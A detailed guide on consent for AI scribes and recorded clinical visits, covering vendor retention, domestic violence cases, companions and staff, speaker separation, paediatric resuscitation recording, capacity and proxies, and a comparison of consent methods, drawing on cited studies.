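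Abridge gives seemingly conflicting information about whether a recording can be deleted early. According to one help page, clinicians can delete a recording in the app at any time, which also deletes any unfinished note, and nobody can recover the recording. But *Accidental Recording in Wrong Patient Appointment* says the company does not support early deletion of individual encounters outside the organisation's standard retention settings. The pages may describe different versions of the product, or deleting in the app may leave a copy on the server until its scheduled deletion date. A clinic should find out which is true before telling this patient that the recording is gone.

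Under Commure's *Data retention policy*, deleting a scribe session removes it from the clinician's account, but Commure keeps it in encrypted storage for the rest of a six-year period. Authorised staff can still access it for legal and audit purposes.

A recording may still exist even if clinicians can't play it. On its page for nurses, Microsoft says in one answer that audio files "aren't retained after processing" and in the next that it keeps audio for up to 90 days.

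Copies made for other purposes may be impossible to delete. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Dragon Copilot* says that the company de-identifies or pseudonymises data for improving its AI. Pseudonymising means replacing names with codes, so someone with the key could still find the patient's data. After full de-identification, the company may be unable to tell which words were the patient's. A court can also override deletion. NNEDV cites a federal court order that required OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs, including chats that users had deleted.

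For this patient, though, the most urgent risk may be the visit note, because their partner might know the password to the patient portal. At UCSF Health, for example, patients can read their visit notes on the portal, and they receive a visit summary there or on paper.

*Privacy Principles for Protecting Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence* (2025), from the US charity Futures Without Violence, advises clinicians to discuss with the patient what they will write and who could see it. It recommends keeping the wording minimal and the information off the portal and insurance statements. Its sample entry for a patient who has disclosed violence mentions education, referrals and follow-up, but not the violence. A scribe's draft is likely to be much more explicit, so the doctor would have to rewrite it before signing.

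The patient can also ask the doctor to leave the violence out of the record. Futures Without Violence suggests that the doctor agree but warn the patient that other clinicians won't have this background at later visits. A colleague might then treat the headaches without knowing about the injury.

The doctor should also ask the patient before deleting the recording. A description of the assault in the patient's own words, recorded soon afterwards, might later help them get a protective order. Since the clinic may refuse to release the audio, the doctor could offer to write down the details the patient wants to preserve and restrict access to that part of the note.

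Before the patient leaves, the doctor should explain the effect of stopping the recording. The doctor could say, "I've stopped recording. The company may still have the first ten minutes for up to 30 days. Let's decide together what goes in your notes." The clinic would need to replace "30 days" with the time its own vendor keeps recordings.

### When to ask again

A clinic should ask for consent again after any event that changes what the patient agreed to or the circumstances in which they agreed, even if the yearly form is still valid.

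| Event | Why the earlier yes may not cover it | What the clinic should do |
|---|---|---|
| A new use | The patient agreed to something narrower | Ask about that use separately |
| A new vendor or longer storage | Someone else holds the audio, or holds it for longer | Give the full explanation again |
| A change in health | A new diagnosis can make routine visits sensitive, and some illnesses affect capacity | Ask whether the patient still wants recording, and check capacity if in doubt |
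| A new person in the room | The newcomer hasn't agreed, and the patient may not want a record of what they say together | Pause and ask both of them |
| A pause at the patient's request | The patient's latest answer was no | Get a yes before resuming |

Adding a question to an old consent script may not be enough. Nabla has a separate sample script for clinics that share the audio, note and transcript with the company to improve its service. It adds a question asking patients to share their data "to improve Nabla" but keeps the statement that the audio "will not be saved and will not be used further by the tool", so patients can't tell what they are agreeing to.

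Storage periods also change. UC Davis Health said in 2025 that recordings were deleted within 10 days, but its patient page now lists 30 days. If the period has become longer, patients who agreed to the shorter one should be told.

The main argument against asking for consent often is that patients tire of it. By the sixth monthly visit, the patient with arthritis may say yes before the doctor has finished the question. If the clinic also repeats the full explanation after every software update, patients will learn to ignore it and may miss a change they would have cared about.

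This is a good reason to limit full explanations to the yearly form and the events in the table. An update that only makes transcription more accurate doesn't need a full explanation. The objection applies less to a ten-second question at each visit, which mainly gives patients an easy chance to say no. A patient who has said yes 11 times without thinking can still say no at the twelfth visit if it concerns something they don't want recorded.

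When a patient refuses, the clinic should note it in the chart and leave the recorder off at later visits rather than ask again each time, because repeated asking can wear patients down. A patient who refuses in January and is asked again every month has to keep refusing, and the clinic can record as soon as they give in once. The yearly form can remind the patient that they are free to change their mind.

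## Companions, staff and other people in the room

If a patient refuses to be recorded, the recorder stays off, whatever anyone else in the room prefers. If the patient agrees, the clinician may still need to ask other people, because the microphone also picks up companions, staff and sometimes bystanders such as the patient in the next bed.

A conversation can involve more relatives than patients. *Coding the negative emotions of family members and patients* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2022) analysed 297 recordings of conversations before high-risk procedures, mostly major operations, at a hospital in Hunan, China. The conversations concerned 292 patients, but only 39 of them took part, along with 430 family members and 109 doctors. The other patients were too ill or too young, or their families had decided not to tell them everything about the illness.

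Relatives outnumbered patients by 11 to one on these recordings, and they also talked about their own lives. The researchers found that 255 of the recordings contained at least one sign of distress. The most common theme was stress over the severity of the illness, the work of caring and the cost. One family member said, "We borrowed money from relatives because we have no income."

Everyone who took part, including the relatives and doctors, gave written consent to the recording and its later analysis, but the absent patients did not. In families that were withholding details from the patient, asking for the patient's consent would have revealed that there was something to discuss. The figures can't be applied to a typical clinic, because routine visits involve fewer people and less distress, but they show that the patient is sometimes not among the speakers.

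### Does the patient's consent cover everyone?

There is a reasonable argument that the patient's consent also covers companions. The visit is the patient's, the note goes into the patient's record, and companions are usually there because the patient wants them. If a husband mentions that the patient has stopped taking her tablets, the doctor can write that down without his permission. By this reasoning, recording his remark shouldn't require his permission either.

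One reason is that companions also talk about themselves. The same husband might add that he has started antidepressants and can't cope with caring for her any longer. A doctor taking notes would probably write "husband under strain". The recording has his voice, the details of his treatment and what he said about caring for her. The patient can decide what happens to her own information, but not to his.

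A companion's voice may be sensitive regardless of what they say. British Columbia's privacy commissioner (OIPC BC) treats voices as biometric data in *PIPA and AI scribes*, because features such as accent and pitch can identify a speaker and suggest their age, ethnicity or emotional state. The guidance, which covers private practices and most primary care clinics in the province, advises clinicians to get express consent from any companion whose voice the AI scribe may capture.

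All-party consent laws also require the agreement of everyone who speaks, so a patient in California can't agree on her husband's behalf. In a one-party state, the doctor's or the patient's agreement is normally enough to make the recording lawful. The law there doesn't require the husband's agreement, so this doesn't show that the patient can give it for him.

A clinic doesn't need a companion's consent to include what they report about the patient in the written note, but it needs both the patient's and the companion's consent to record the visit.

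### What the clinic owes each person

Companions are the clearest case. The table gives a judgement about each of the other groups too.

| Person | What the clinic owes them | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Companion who may speak | Consent | The recording captures their voice and often their private life |
| Staff | Consent when the clinic introduces the scribe, then notice each time | They may appear in many recordings a day |
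| Student | Consent, requested by someone who doesn't assess them | A student may fear that refusing will affect their marks |
| Interpreter | Consent, arranged before the visit | Every exchange goes through their voice |
| Patient overheard through a curtain | Protection from being recorded, or consent if that is impossible | They are having a separate, private conversation |
| Absent relative under discussion | Neither consent nor notice | The recording doesn't include their voice, and contacting them could reveal the patient's visit |

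In British Columbia, a guardian can decide about a child's personal information only if the child is incapable of deciding, and the law sets no age at which a child becomes capable. A 15-year-old who comes to a parent's appointment should usually be asked directly for consent.

What staff say is harder to classify because they talk about both work and themselves. OIPC BC says that information an employee produces as part of the job is "work product", which doesn't require consent. A nurse's description of a wound would probably qualify, but the nurse's holiday plans and the biometric data in the nurse's voice may be personal information, which does require consent. Because a recording can't be limited to work product in advance, the commissioner's office recommends getting employees' consent before using a scribe. In some circumstances it allows employers to offer an opt-out instead, but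 patients must give express consent.

Staff disagree about what they should be asked or told when a colleague uses an AI scribe. Jalilian, Manafi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 52 intensive care clinicians at UCLA, including nurses and respiratory therapists, for *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit*. One nurse wanted whoever was using the scribe to ask at the start, "Is everyone OK with that?" Another wanted the user to tell everybody that it was on and explain how they would use it. A respiratory therapist didn't know whether the system kept audio, a transcript or only a summary.

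If the clinic asks a whole team at once, a junior nurse is unlikely to object in front of the senior doctor who wants the scribe. Staff could refuse more easily if the clinic asked each of them privately when it introduced the scribe. Another therapist also thought recording "could affect the frankness of how someone describes a case". This was a prediction, because UCLA had not yet used the scribe in its intensive care units. But a nurse who keeps quiet about a doubtful diagnosis could put a patient at risk.

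An interpreter has to translate the consent request as well as the visit. When a relative interprets, the doctor can't tell whether "yes" is the patient's answer or the relative's. A professional interpreter should therefore translate the request for the patient, by phone if necessary.

On a shared ward, the doctor often can't get valid consent from everyone within earshot. A junior doctor interviewed for *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* pointed out that some patients on the ward probably lack capacity to consent, and one of them may be behind the curtain. One-party consent is little help if a phone picks up the next patient talking to another doctor, because the doctor who started the recording isn't taking part in that conversation. The federal Wiretap Act covers only intentional interception, so an accidental pickup is probably not a violation, but a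 hospital that knows it happens every day has a weaker claim that the pickup was unintentional. Moving the patient to a side room, or leaving the scribe off, avoids the problem.

People can also end up in a recording without speaking. OIPC BC cites an October 2025 decision by Ontario's privacy commissioner about a hospital where an AI transcription tool was accidentally activated during clinical rounds, while staff were discussing patients. The remedy for that kind of breach is better control of the software, because nobody had planned to record and so nobody could have asked for consent.

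Absent relatives are different because the doctor often has a good reason to discuss them. A sister's breast cancer at 38 affects the patient's own risk, and the doctor can't phone the sister for permission without disclosing that the patient has been to the clinic. But the sister's divorce probably doesn't belong in the note. Huang and colleagues found that casual remarks about family members sometimes got into scribes' drafts, and doctors then had to correct them. NHS England says the clinician should remove information about other people if the record doesn't need it, but editing the note doesn't remove that information from the audio.

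### When the patient says yes and the daughter says no

Suppose a patient agrees to a scribe, but the daughter who manages the patient's tablets objects. OIPC BC's two solutions are for the daughter to stay out of the conversation or for the clinician to take notes another way.

For this visit, turning the recorder off is better than asking the daughter to keep quiet. If she keeps quiet, the doctor may never hear that the patient skips the water tablets before long bus journeys. Without the recorder, the doctor has to type and makes less eye contact with the patient, but that is a smaller loss. If the patient had a sore throat and the daughter had only given them a lift, it would make more sense for her to sit quietly or wait outside.

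Turning off the recorder when the daughter objects lets her overrule the patient's wish to record the visit. But she can't stop the appointment or prevent the doctor from writing a note. She is only refusing to have her own voice recorded, and the patient has no right to a recording of it. The doctor could instead pause the recorder whenever she speaks, though this would soon become impractical in a lively three-way conversation.

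A relative may object to recording for a bad reason, such as not wanting a record of how they treat the patient. The doctor should therefore offer to see the patient alone for part of the visit and ask again about recording then. If the relative is the patient's proxy, their answer may count as the patient's as well as their own.

The daughter might also agree and then change her mind. The law firm McDermott advises in *All About AI Scribes* that anyone who has consented can ask for the recording to stop, and that the clinic must then consider whether to keep what it already has. The patient may still want a note from the first part of the visit. The doctor could use that part for the patient's history, leave out what the daughter said about herself, and delete the audio as soon as the vendor's system allows.

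### Asking everyone, including people who arrive late

The procedure in the University of Pennsylvania pilot was for clinicians to confirm consent with the patient and "any other parties present" before recording. This is good practice, but Duggan and colleagues did not measure how often the 46 clinicians followed it. No health system seems to have published a figure for how often clinicians ask companions for consent.

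Charts may not show whether a companion consented. CTRC tells California clinicians to get consent from everyone in the room and warns that signs alone are not enough. But its sample script doesn't mention companions, and its sample chart entry records only that the "patient was informed" and agreed. A clinic that copied the entry would have no evidence that a companion had consented. The entry could instead read "Patient and daughter both agreed to recording", which would add a few seconds of typing.

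CTRC's guide doesn't cover people who come in after recording has started and so miss the consent question. This gap is likely to matter more in large conversations, such as the intensive care discussions Jalilian and colleagues describe, which involve many speakers from several professions.

The clinician could pause the recorder when someone comes in and say, "We're recording this so software can draft my notes. Are you happy for me to carry on?" If five people joined and each exchange took ten seconds, asking them all would take less than a minute. The interruptions might be more of a nuisance than the time, especially while the clinician is giving bad news.

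A clinic can reduce interruptions by asking staff for consent in advance. For those who agree, a light on the recorder or a sign on the door is then enough notice, and the clinician has to stop only for relatives and anyone else who hasn't agreed. One trainee in the UCLA interviews warned of "consent fatigue", which is more likely if the same nurse has to say yes 12 times in a shift.

### Can software leave someone out?

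If software could remove the daughter's voice, the patient could have the scribe and the daughter could speak freely. Scribe software is already designed to identify who is speaking, so removing one speaker may sound like a small extra step.

Speaker separation makes mistakes, though. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how scribes work, explains that software can get the words right but credit them to the wrong person. If the patient's daughter says, "I had a heart attack at 50", the note might give the heart attack to the patient. The doctor could easily miss the error because the sentence would read naturally. Checking the note is therefore more important when companions are in the room, whether or not they consent.

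The software has to capture the daughter's speech before it can identify it as hers, so deleting it afterwards doesn't give her what she asked for and may not satisfy an all-party law. The patient's replies can also reveal what she said. To recognise her reliably, the software might create a voiceprint, which would give the clinic a sensitive new record of someone who had asked not to be recorded. McDermott warns that using voiceprints to tell speakers apart may trigger state biometric laws.

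Another approach is to keep measurements of the sound and discard the speech. Feng, Avramidis and colleagues (2026), in *VoxCare*, tested this over ten weeks with 255 staff at a Los Angeles hospital, who wore a small phone. Once a minute, the phone listened for 20 seconds and calculated features such as pitch, loudness and a set of numbers describing the tone of the sound. It saved only these features, not the audio, so nobody could play back a conversation.

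The phone did this to every voice it picked up. A separate program later labelled each short stretch as the wearer's speech, someone else's speech, or silence and noise, so that researchers could keep the wearer's part. Until then, the stored data included patients and colleagues who had not enrolled. The paper describes informed consent from the participating staff but mentions none from people near them. Some of those people might have wanted to know about the study, which was funded by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency.

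Keeping less information also made the speakers harder to separate. The researchers tested the program on meetings recorded with the same kind of phone. It attributed speech to the wrong side, wearer or other people, for 7.7% of the speaking time. A larger model that used the full audio did so for 1.1%. In 20 minutes of speech:

20 minutes × 7.7% ≈ 92 seconds

20 minutes × 1.1% ≈ 13 seconds

Both programs also missed some speech altogether. Errors could be more frequent in a hospital, because privacy rules kept the researchers from training or testing the program on hospital audio.

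Sound features work well for studying how often nurses talk or how tense they sound, and they expose bystanders much less than audio does. They can't be used to draft a note, because that depends on the words. They also aren't harmless, because someone could use pitch and loudness to estimate how agitated bystanders are, as Feng and colleagues did for the wearers. A badge saying "This device measures sound but doesn't store speech" would at least have given bystanders notice.

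### Recording the resuscitation of a child

The usual ways of asking for consent do not work when a child has stopped breathing, because the parents are in no state to answer for the child. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes consent for very ill emergency patients as an unresolved problem.

*Who Is in the Room?* (De Masi, Manzano and colleagues, 2026) discusses hospitals that record sound and video of paediatric emergencies. Software can use the recordings to document procedures, assess the team's performance and train new models. It is a position paper by researchers in Geneva, so its arguments draw on earlier studies and its proposal is untested.

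Parents watching a resuscitation have no time to reflect and can take in little of an explanation. They may also feel unable to refuse the people trying to save their child, and a clinician who stops to ask for consent has less attention for the treatment. The recording also captures the parents' own voices and grief, so the hospital needs their permission for themselves as well as for their child.

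One substitute for asking first is presumed consent, which means acting on the assumption that someone would agree if they could be asked. According to guidance on AI in emergency medicine cited by De Masi and colleagues, this may be necessary when a life is at risk. The assumption is safe for resuscitating a child, because almost every parent would want it. It is also fairly safe for a recording that helps the team keep track of which drugs the child has had. It is much less safe for using the recording to train a company's software, which does nothing for the child and which many parents might refuse.

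Deferred consent means going ahead and asking afterwards, as researchers do in some emergency trials. A review cited by De Masi and colleagues found that people accept it most readily for low-risk treatments that have to start quickly. They doubt that this acceptance extends to continuous video in which everyone is identifiable. Deferred consent also comes too late for parents to refuse the recording, so they can decide only what happens to it.

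That decision has several parts, because one recording may be used for the child's notes, a team debrief, staff training, quality checks and software development. De Masi and colleagues propose that recording begin on the hospital's authority. Within 48 hours, a digital system would contact the family, explain each use and let them allow or refuse each one. Until the family chose, the most restrictive settings would apply, and they could change their minds later.

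The best feature of this plan is that the hospital can't treat silence as agreement. The timing is harder to get right. A team that wants to review a resuscitation at the end of the shift would have to do so without the footage, unless the parents had already answered. Some of the children will have died, and parents in the first two days of bereavement should not get an automated message about algorithm development. A member of staff who knows the family could make the first contact, with the footage locked for as long as the parents need. The parents should be able to choose deletion, although the hospital may have to keep a recording if the death is investigated.

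The plan also depends on computer systems that many hospitals don't have. Hospitals often keep records for care, training and quality checks in separate systems, with no common way of tracking where a file came from, so a refusal entered in one might never reach the others. De Masi and colleagues see this as a design problem to work on rather than a reason to delay. Until a hospital solves it, it is safer to keep the footage in one place and not copy it for other uses.

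Staff have their own reasons to worry about who sees the footage. The paper proposes that the clinicians involved control it and review it as a team, and that managers and developers get access only with separate consent. One reason is that people act differently when watched. In a study the paper cites, clinicians cleaned their hands 3.75 times an hour when observed and 1.48 times otherwise. Observation can therefore benefit patients, but a doctor who fears blame might avoid an unusual treatment that is right for the child, and software trained on the footage would learn from atypical behaviour.

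De Masi and colleagues say parents should also have access to the footage, because seeing it can help some of them understand what happened. It can also distress them again, so a clinician should watch it with them. The paper recommends that hospitals evaluating these systems measure parents' distress and staff stress as well as technical accuracy.

Of everyone recorded, the child has the longest-lasting interest in what happens to the video. De Masi and colleagues imagine a three-year-old who learns at 18 that a company trained commercial AI on the video of their resuscitation. They want hospitals to treat children as people with their own rights, to include parents and, where appropriate, young people in decisions about these systems, and to set storage periods with the child's whole life in mind. A hospital could wait to allow commercial training until the child is old enough to decide.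 But it would then have to store the video for up to 15 years and find the patient, so in most cases it would be simpler to rule out commercial training and delete the video once the team has learned from it.

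## Serious illness and the limits of written consent

A patient consents to being recorded by understanding the request and freely agreeing to it. The signed form that many clinics keep as proof is only evidence of that consent, though staff can come to treat it as the consent itself. In serious illness a signature is often poor evidence, because a patient may sign without taking anything in, or may understand perfectly but be too weak to sign.

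### What a signature shows

A dated signature is good evidence that a patient agreed to the form's wording on that day. If the form named the vendor and the patient later claims nobody mentioned a company, the clinic has a strong answer. The signature doesn't show whether the patient read the form, understood it or felt able to refuse. It also can't show what the patient wants at a visit three months later.

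Some laws require a signature, such as Maine's law on AI in therapy. But US research rules let an ethics board waive the signature for some low-risk studies while requiring researchers to obtain consent, so regulators evidently see signing and consenting as separate.

Serious illness makes it harder to tell whether a signature reflects informed consent. Suppose a patient whose cancer has spread to the spine signs a recording form half an hour after taking morphine. The signature looks the same as one from that morning, when the patient was clear-headed. Asking just before the dose isn't much better, because a patient in severe pain may sign anything to get treatment started. An exhausted patient given a four-page form will probably sign the last page without reading the rest.

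Consent is hard to time when the doctor has bad news. A patient asked before hearing scan results may think they are agreeing to the recording of a routine appointment, but one who has just learned that their cancer has spread can hardly concentrate on where the audio goes. A reasonable compromise is to ask beforehand, mention that the recording will include the results, and check at the end whether the patient still wants the clinic to keep it. The doctor should offer that last choice only if the vendor can delete the recording early.

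Some patients have very little time left. *Older People's Voices Matter!*, a study of wearable devices in palliative care (care that concentrates on symptoms and difficult decisions in serious illness), recruited 14 patients over 65 for interviews. Three died before their interview, four became more ill and two withdrew, which left five, even though the researchers held interviews within three days of getting a patient's contact details. If a consent form lasts a year, such a patient could easily lose the ability to change their mind before it expires.

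### Capacity and proxies

The law presumes that an adult has capacity, so a diagnosis of dementia or a brain tumour doesn't by itself show that a patient is unable to consent. A clinician can check understanding by explaining the recording, then asking the patient what the phone will do, who will receive the recording and what happens if the patient says no. A patient who replies that the phone is for calling their daughter has not understood. The patient must also be able to weigh the decision, which is impossible for someone who believes that refusing will make the nurses stop bringing food.

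A patient can lose and regain the capacity to consent within a day. Delirium, a sudden confusion that infections and drugs can cause, often gets worse in the evening and may ease by morning. Unlike a decision about emergency surgery, a decision about using a scribe can wait until then, because the doctor can type the notes. If capacity is in doubt, the simplest option is to leave the recorder off.

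When capacity is unlikely to return, a proxy can decide. Patients can appoint one in advance, and most US states list the relatives who can decide if they haven't. The proxy should choose what the patient would have chosen, and go by the patient's interests only if nobody knows what the patient would have chosen. For example, a son shouldn't agree to a scribe for a mother who disliked being recorded, even if he would accept one for himself.

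A proxy can more reasonably agree to a software scribe than to the use of recordings to train a vendor's software. A scribe helps the patient a little by freeing the doctor to look at them. Training does nothing for the patient, so the proxy would need some evidence that the patient would have wanted to contribute. It is also unclear whether a proxy's power to make healthcare decisions includes consenting for the patient under an all-party recording law. California has such a law, so a clinic there would be safer not recording patients who can't consent for themselves.

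### How 269 eligible patients became 114

The Palliative Care Communication Research Initiative (PCCRI) recorded hospital consultations between palliative care teams and patients with advanced cancer. *Design of, and enrollment in, the palliative care communication research initiative* (Gramling, Gajary-Coots and colleagues, 2015) covers its first 13 months, at the University of Rochester Medical Center in New York State, and gives an unusually detailed account of asking very ill people for permission to record.

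After a patient had met someone from the palliative care team, a team member asked whether they would be willing to hear about a study of communication. Research staff then explained the study fully to those who were interested, in their hospital rooms, and those who agreed signed a form. If a patient lacked capacity, an official healthcare proxy could sign. A research assistant placed a small recorder somewhere unobtrusive, such as the bedside table, and showed participants how to stop it.

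| Stage, January 2014 to February 2015 | Patients |
|---|---|
| New palliative care consultations | 1,173 |
| Eligible (estimate) | 269 |
| Invited to hear about the study | 188 |
| Agreed to hear more | 143 |
| Enrolled, themselves or through a proxy | 114 |

The number of eligible patients is an estimate because the researchers collected data only on people who joined. They applied the service's historical figures, in which 45% of new consultations were for cancer and 51% of those patients had full capacity to make medical decisions:

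1,173 × 45% × 51% ≈ 269

The study enrolled 42% of the estimated 269 eligible patients. That estimate includes only patients with full capacity, but 14% of those enrolled, about 16 people, joined through a proxy. Gramling and colleagues assumed that the number of patients with an available proxy would roughly equal the number excluded for other reasons, such as not speaking English.

Patients who couldn't decide for themselves were much less likely to be recorded. About 98 patients enrolled themselves, or 36% of the 269. The same historical figures imply around 259 cancer patients without full capacity, and the 16 who enrolled through a proxy were only about 6% of that group. The 6% is a rough figure, since some of the 259 would have been ineligible anyway and others had no proxy at the hospital.

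Some patients stayed out of the study for reasons unrelated to recording. Of the 143 who agreed to hear more, 23 declined and two wanted to take part but saw the palliative care team before they could finish the consent process. The published figures don't account for four others. The researchers didn't ask people why they declined, but those who volunteered a reason most often said they had no energy, felt overwhelmed or wanted to wait for relatives, who would have arrived too late. Others may have disliked the idea of being recorded but not said so.

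In a study of visits about docetaxel, a chemotherapy drug, 50 of the 102 patients approached took part (49%), compared with 61% of those invited in Rochester. Both figures are far below the agreement rate of more than 99% that Kaiser reports for its scribe. But taking part in research requires more of patients than agreeing to a scribe does. The Rochester study involved 20 questions and six months of follow-up, and patients in pilot testing had often found more than 20 questions too burdensome. The two studies therefore can't show how many seriously ill patients would refuse a scribe.

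They do suggest that many are willing to take part in recorded research. No patient or proxy in Rochester objected to being invited, and many said, unprompted, that they were grateful for the chance to help future patients. If a hospital never asked very ill people, to spare them, it would deny them that chance.

### Whose conversations are missing

Clarfeld, Gramling and colleagues (2020) report in *A General Model of Conversational Dynamics* that the full cohort included 240 patients in Rochester and San Francisco. Four withdrew, three died and two left hospital before the consultation was complete, which left recordings of 360 conversations with 231 patients. Most of the patients missing from the recordings had never enrolled.

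The study excluded people who didn't speak English and people who had already chosen comfort care only. It also missed many who were confused, exhausted or waiting for their families. Black patients, however, made up 12% of the first-year sample, almost exactly their share of the Rochester service's patients. When the researchers couldn't approach everyone, they gave priority to patients from groups that medical research has often neglected.

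The gaps matter because researchers use these recordings to establish what a typical conversation looks like. Clarfeld and colleagues classified each speaking turn as short (up to seven words) or long, then calculated how often each sequence of short and long turns occurred. The method protects privacy well because it doesn't depend on what anyone said. They found that 42% of turns on the patient's side were long, compared with 53% of clinicians' turns.

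Suppose a company used those figures to give doctors feedback. A patient too breathless to say more than three words at a time would have almost no long turns. The software might then report that the doctor had dominated the conversation, when the doctor was trying to spare the patient effort. A doctor who wanted a better score might ask more open questions, which would make the visit harder for the patient. The recordings probably include few patients this ill, because many would have had no energy for the study.

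Relatives complicate the figures further. The transcribers couldn't always tell them from patients, so Clarfeld and colleagues counted everyone on the patient's side as the "patient". If a doctor talks for ten minutes, a son for nine and the patient for one, the doctor and the "patient" are recorded as talking equally, although the patient hardly spoke. Clarfeld and colleagues explain this convention clearly, but a developer who reused the results could overlook it.

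Proxy consent can bring in some of the patients who are too ill to give written consent. *Implementation of a digital distress detection system in palliative care* describes a test of bed sensors, including a microphone, on a ten-bed palliative care ward in Freiburg, Germany. The sensors were meant to detect distress in patients who could no longer express themselves, and researchers fitted them to the beds of patients whose proxies had consented. A system like this can't be tested properly on people who are well enough to sign a form. Proxy consent is easier to justify here than for training a scribe, because the system was intended for patients in the same condition.

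### CommSense and the views of patients

CommSense, an app from the University of Virginia, scores how clinicians communicate. It runs on mobile devices such as smartwatches, records the conversation and uses language models to measure things like how much the clinician talks, how much jargon they use and how often they express empathy. According to the university's *CommSense* project summary, the team had recorded 51 encounters between seven clinicians and 36 palliative care patients, all English-speaking adults, by August 2025.

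The team surveyed participants after the encounters and calls the system's acceptability promising. But its summary doesn't include what the patients answered, how many refused or how staff asked for consent. CommSense's *Publications* list from early 2026 has no paper on the patient recordings either. Readers therefore can't yet judge from published work whether these patients understood the watch or felt free to decline it.

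The published opinions come from an earlier test without patients. In *Feasibility and acceptability testing of CommSense* (LeBaron, Flickinger and colleagues, 2023), 40 people, 35 of them students, wore the watch and read scripted conversations with a member of the research team. All 40 had given informed consent. Afterwards, 37 said they would be willing to use CommSense, and 38 thought it could help clinicians communicate more compassionately. These are the views of people who would receive the feedback, so they are weak evidence of how a dying patient would feel about the watch.

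One survey question asked how participants would like to start a recording. The options included having the watch start by itself when it detected that it was in a clinic. That would be convenient for a busy clinician, but the watch could record patients before anyone had asked for their consent.

Consent may also need to cover the project's long-term plans. LeBaron, Boukhechba and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Use of Wearable Sensors and Natural Language Processing Technology*, imagine a cancer clinic that uses the watches "with consent from all participants". A doctor there learns that they talked for 89% of a visit, the team compares its performance with other clinics, and a hospital administrator gets a monthly report. Many patients would gladly help their doctor listen better, but they might not expect their conversation to be used to compare clinics. Whoever asks for consent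 should mention this use.

In *A qualitative study with patients, care-partners, clinicians, and bioethicists*, Rhee, Miller and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people about AI in palliative care more generally: six patients, four care partners, five clinicians, three bioethicists and four people who were both clinicians and bioethicists. Participants put the relationship between doctor and patient ahead of how well the AI performed, and thought people had an intuition that AI lacks. They wanted oversight of the tools and a way to educate patients about them. Still, they thought AI could make care more efficient and consistent.

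The patients and care partners all came from one hospital clinic, and the researchers chose the professionals partly for their interest in AI, so other people may have different views. Rhee and colleagues recommend using data only for clinical care. A hospital that followed this advice couldn't train software on a scribe's recordings of dying patients, and researchers would have to recruit volunteers as the PCCRI did, with the gaps that leaves. The restriction still seems justified, because a patient who agrees to a scribe in the last weeks of life is unlikely to be thinking about software development.

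*Is it acceptable to video record palliative care consultations for research*, a study at an English hospice, supports letting seriously ill volunteers take part. It reports concerns that video could change the consultation or threaten confidentiality, but the researchers concluded that recording was still acceptable with safeguards. They also concluded that staff should judge case by case how vulnerable a person is and how freely they can consent.

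### Five ways to get consent and check it

Clinics can seek consent in ways other than a written form. The table compares five methods. The entries are judgements, because no study seems to have compared all five for recorded visits.

| Method | What the patient has to do | What it can show | Proof a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed consent | Read and write | Agreement to specific wording | Strong for the wording and date |
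| Recorded spoken consent | Listen and say yes | How the clinician asked and how the patient answered | Strong if the clinic keeps the clip, otherwise none |
| Teach-back | Listen and explain | Understanding at that moment | A chart entry, ideally quoting the patient |
| Proxy consent with the patient's assent | Show whether they mind | What someone who knows the patient thinks they would want | The proxy's signature or a chart entry |
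| Repeated brief checks | Say a word or nod | Willingness that day | A line in the chart for each visit |

Signed consent works best for patients who are well enough to read. They can take a copy home and show it to their family, which helps if they have forgotten the conversation. Signed consent is the only one of the five that satisfies a law requiring the patient's own written authorisation. The main danger is that a signed form looks equally convincing whether or not the patient understood it, so staff may stop checking.

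Recorded spoken consent suits a patient who can't hold a pen. It also preserves details that a form leaves out, such as a long hesitation or a doctor who rushed the question. Because the recorder has to be running to capture consent, the doctor should ask first, start recording only after the patient says yes, and then have the patient confirm it on the recording. If the clinic's vendor deletes recordings after 14 days, the clinic would have no recorded consent to play to a court a year later. The clinic could save the ten seconds of consent separately, but it would then be keeping a sample of the patient's voice for years and should tell the patient so.

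In teach-back, patients repeat the information in their own words. The doctor might say, "I want to check that I explained this properly. Can you tell me what happens to the recording?" If the patient wrongly says it stays on the phone, the doctor knows what to explain again. Teach-back is the most direct test of understanding of the five. If it added 30 seconds to a 40-second script, asking for consent would use up most of the time a scribe saves on a visit.

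Teach-back can feel like an exam to someone who is already struggling. A patient who has trouble speaking after a stroke may understand everything and still fail, unless the doctor accepts pointing or nodding. A correct answer also doesn't show that the patient felt free to refuse, and the patient may forget the explanation within hours. The doctor can write the patient's answer in the chart, which would be better evidence in a dispute than an automatic line saying the patient consented.

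Proxy consent makes it possible to include people who can't consent themselves. Their wishes still count if they are also asked for their assent, which is a willingness to go along with something they lack the capacity to consent to. But proxies can guess wrong, a tired relative may agree simply to please the doctor, and staff may miss a refusal that the patient can't put into words. In *Detecting Distress in Cognitively Impaired People to Prevent Suffering*, a protocol for a study of distress sensors, a patient representative advising the researchers recommended asking informal carers how a person typically shows distress. A daughter who knows that her father hums when he is upset could then recognise that he wants the recording to stop.

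Brief checks can remind patients that they are being recorded. In *Recruitment and Participation of Black Home Health Care Patients*, patients were comfortable with audio recording, and some reported that they had forgotten about it. But a patient who has forgotten the recorder can't decide to switch it off. A doctor can remind them by asking, "The recorder's still on. Is that all right?" This question can be intrusive just after someone has learned that they are dying. And if a patient has lost capacity since the last check, asking again can't make their consent valid.

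Using every method at every visit would be too much for staff and for the relationship between patient and clinician. Barr, Gramling and Vosoughi, who have written about the spread of visit recording, warn against burdening that relationship. *Exploring the application of Artificial Intelligence in palliative care*, a research review, found that palliative care clinicians had reported severe staff shortages and "no spare capacity" to learn new systems.

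A sensible routine would use teach-back when a patient first agrees and again after a marked change in their health, and a brief check at visits in between. A signature is worth adding where the law requires it or the recording will be kept after the patient's treatment ends. If a patient loses capacity, the clinic can ask the patient's proxy for consent or leave the scribe off.

### One patient, from diagnosis to death

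Suppose a patient learns that she has lung cancer and that it has spread. Before she goes home, she signs one consent form for the scribe and another that lets the hospital keep recordings in a research archive. Both forms appear valid. At her next visit, the doctor asks her what the archive is, and she does not know. After the doctor explains it again, she understands and agrees to university research but refuses to let companies use the recordings. The hospital can rely on this answer, which differs from the one she signed.

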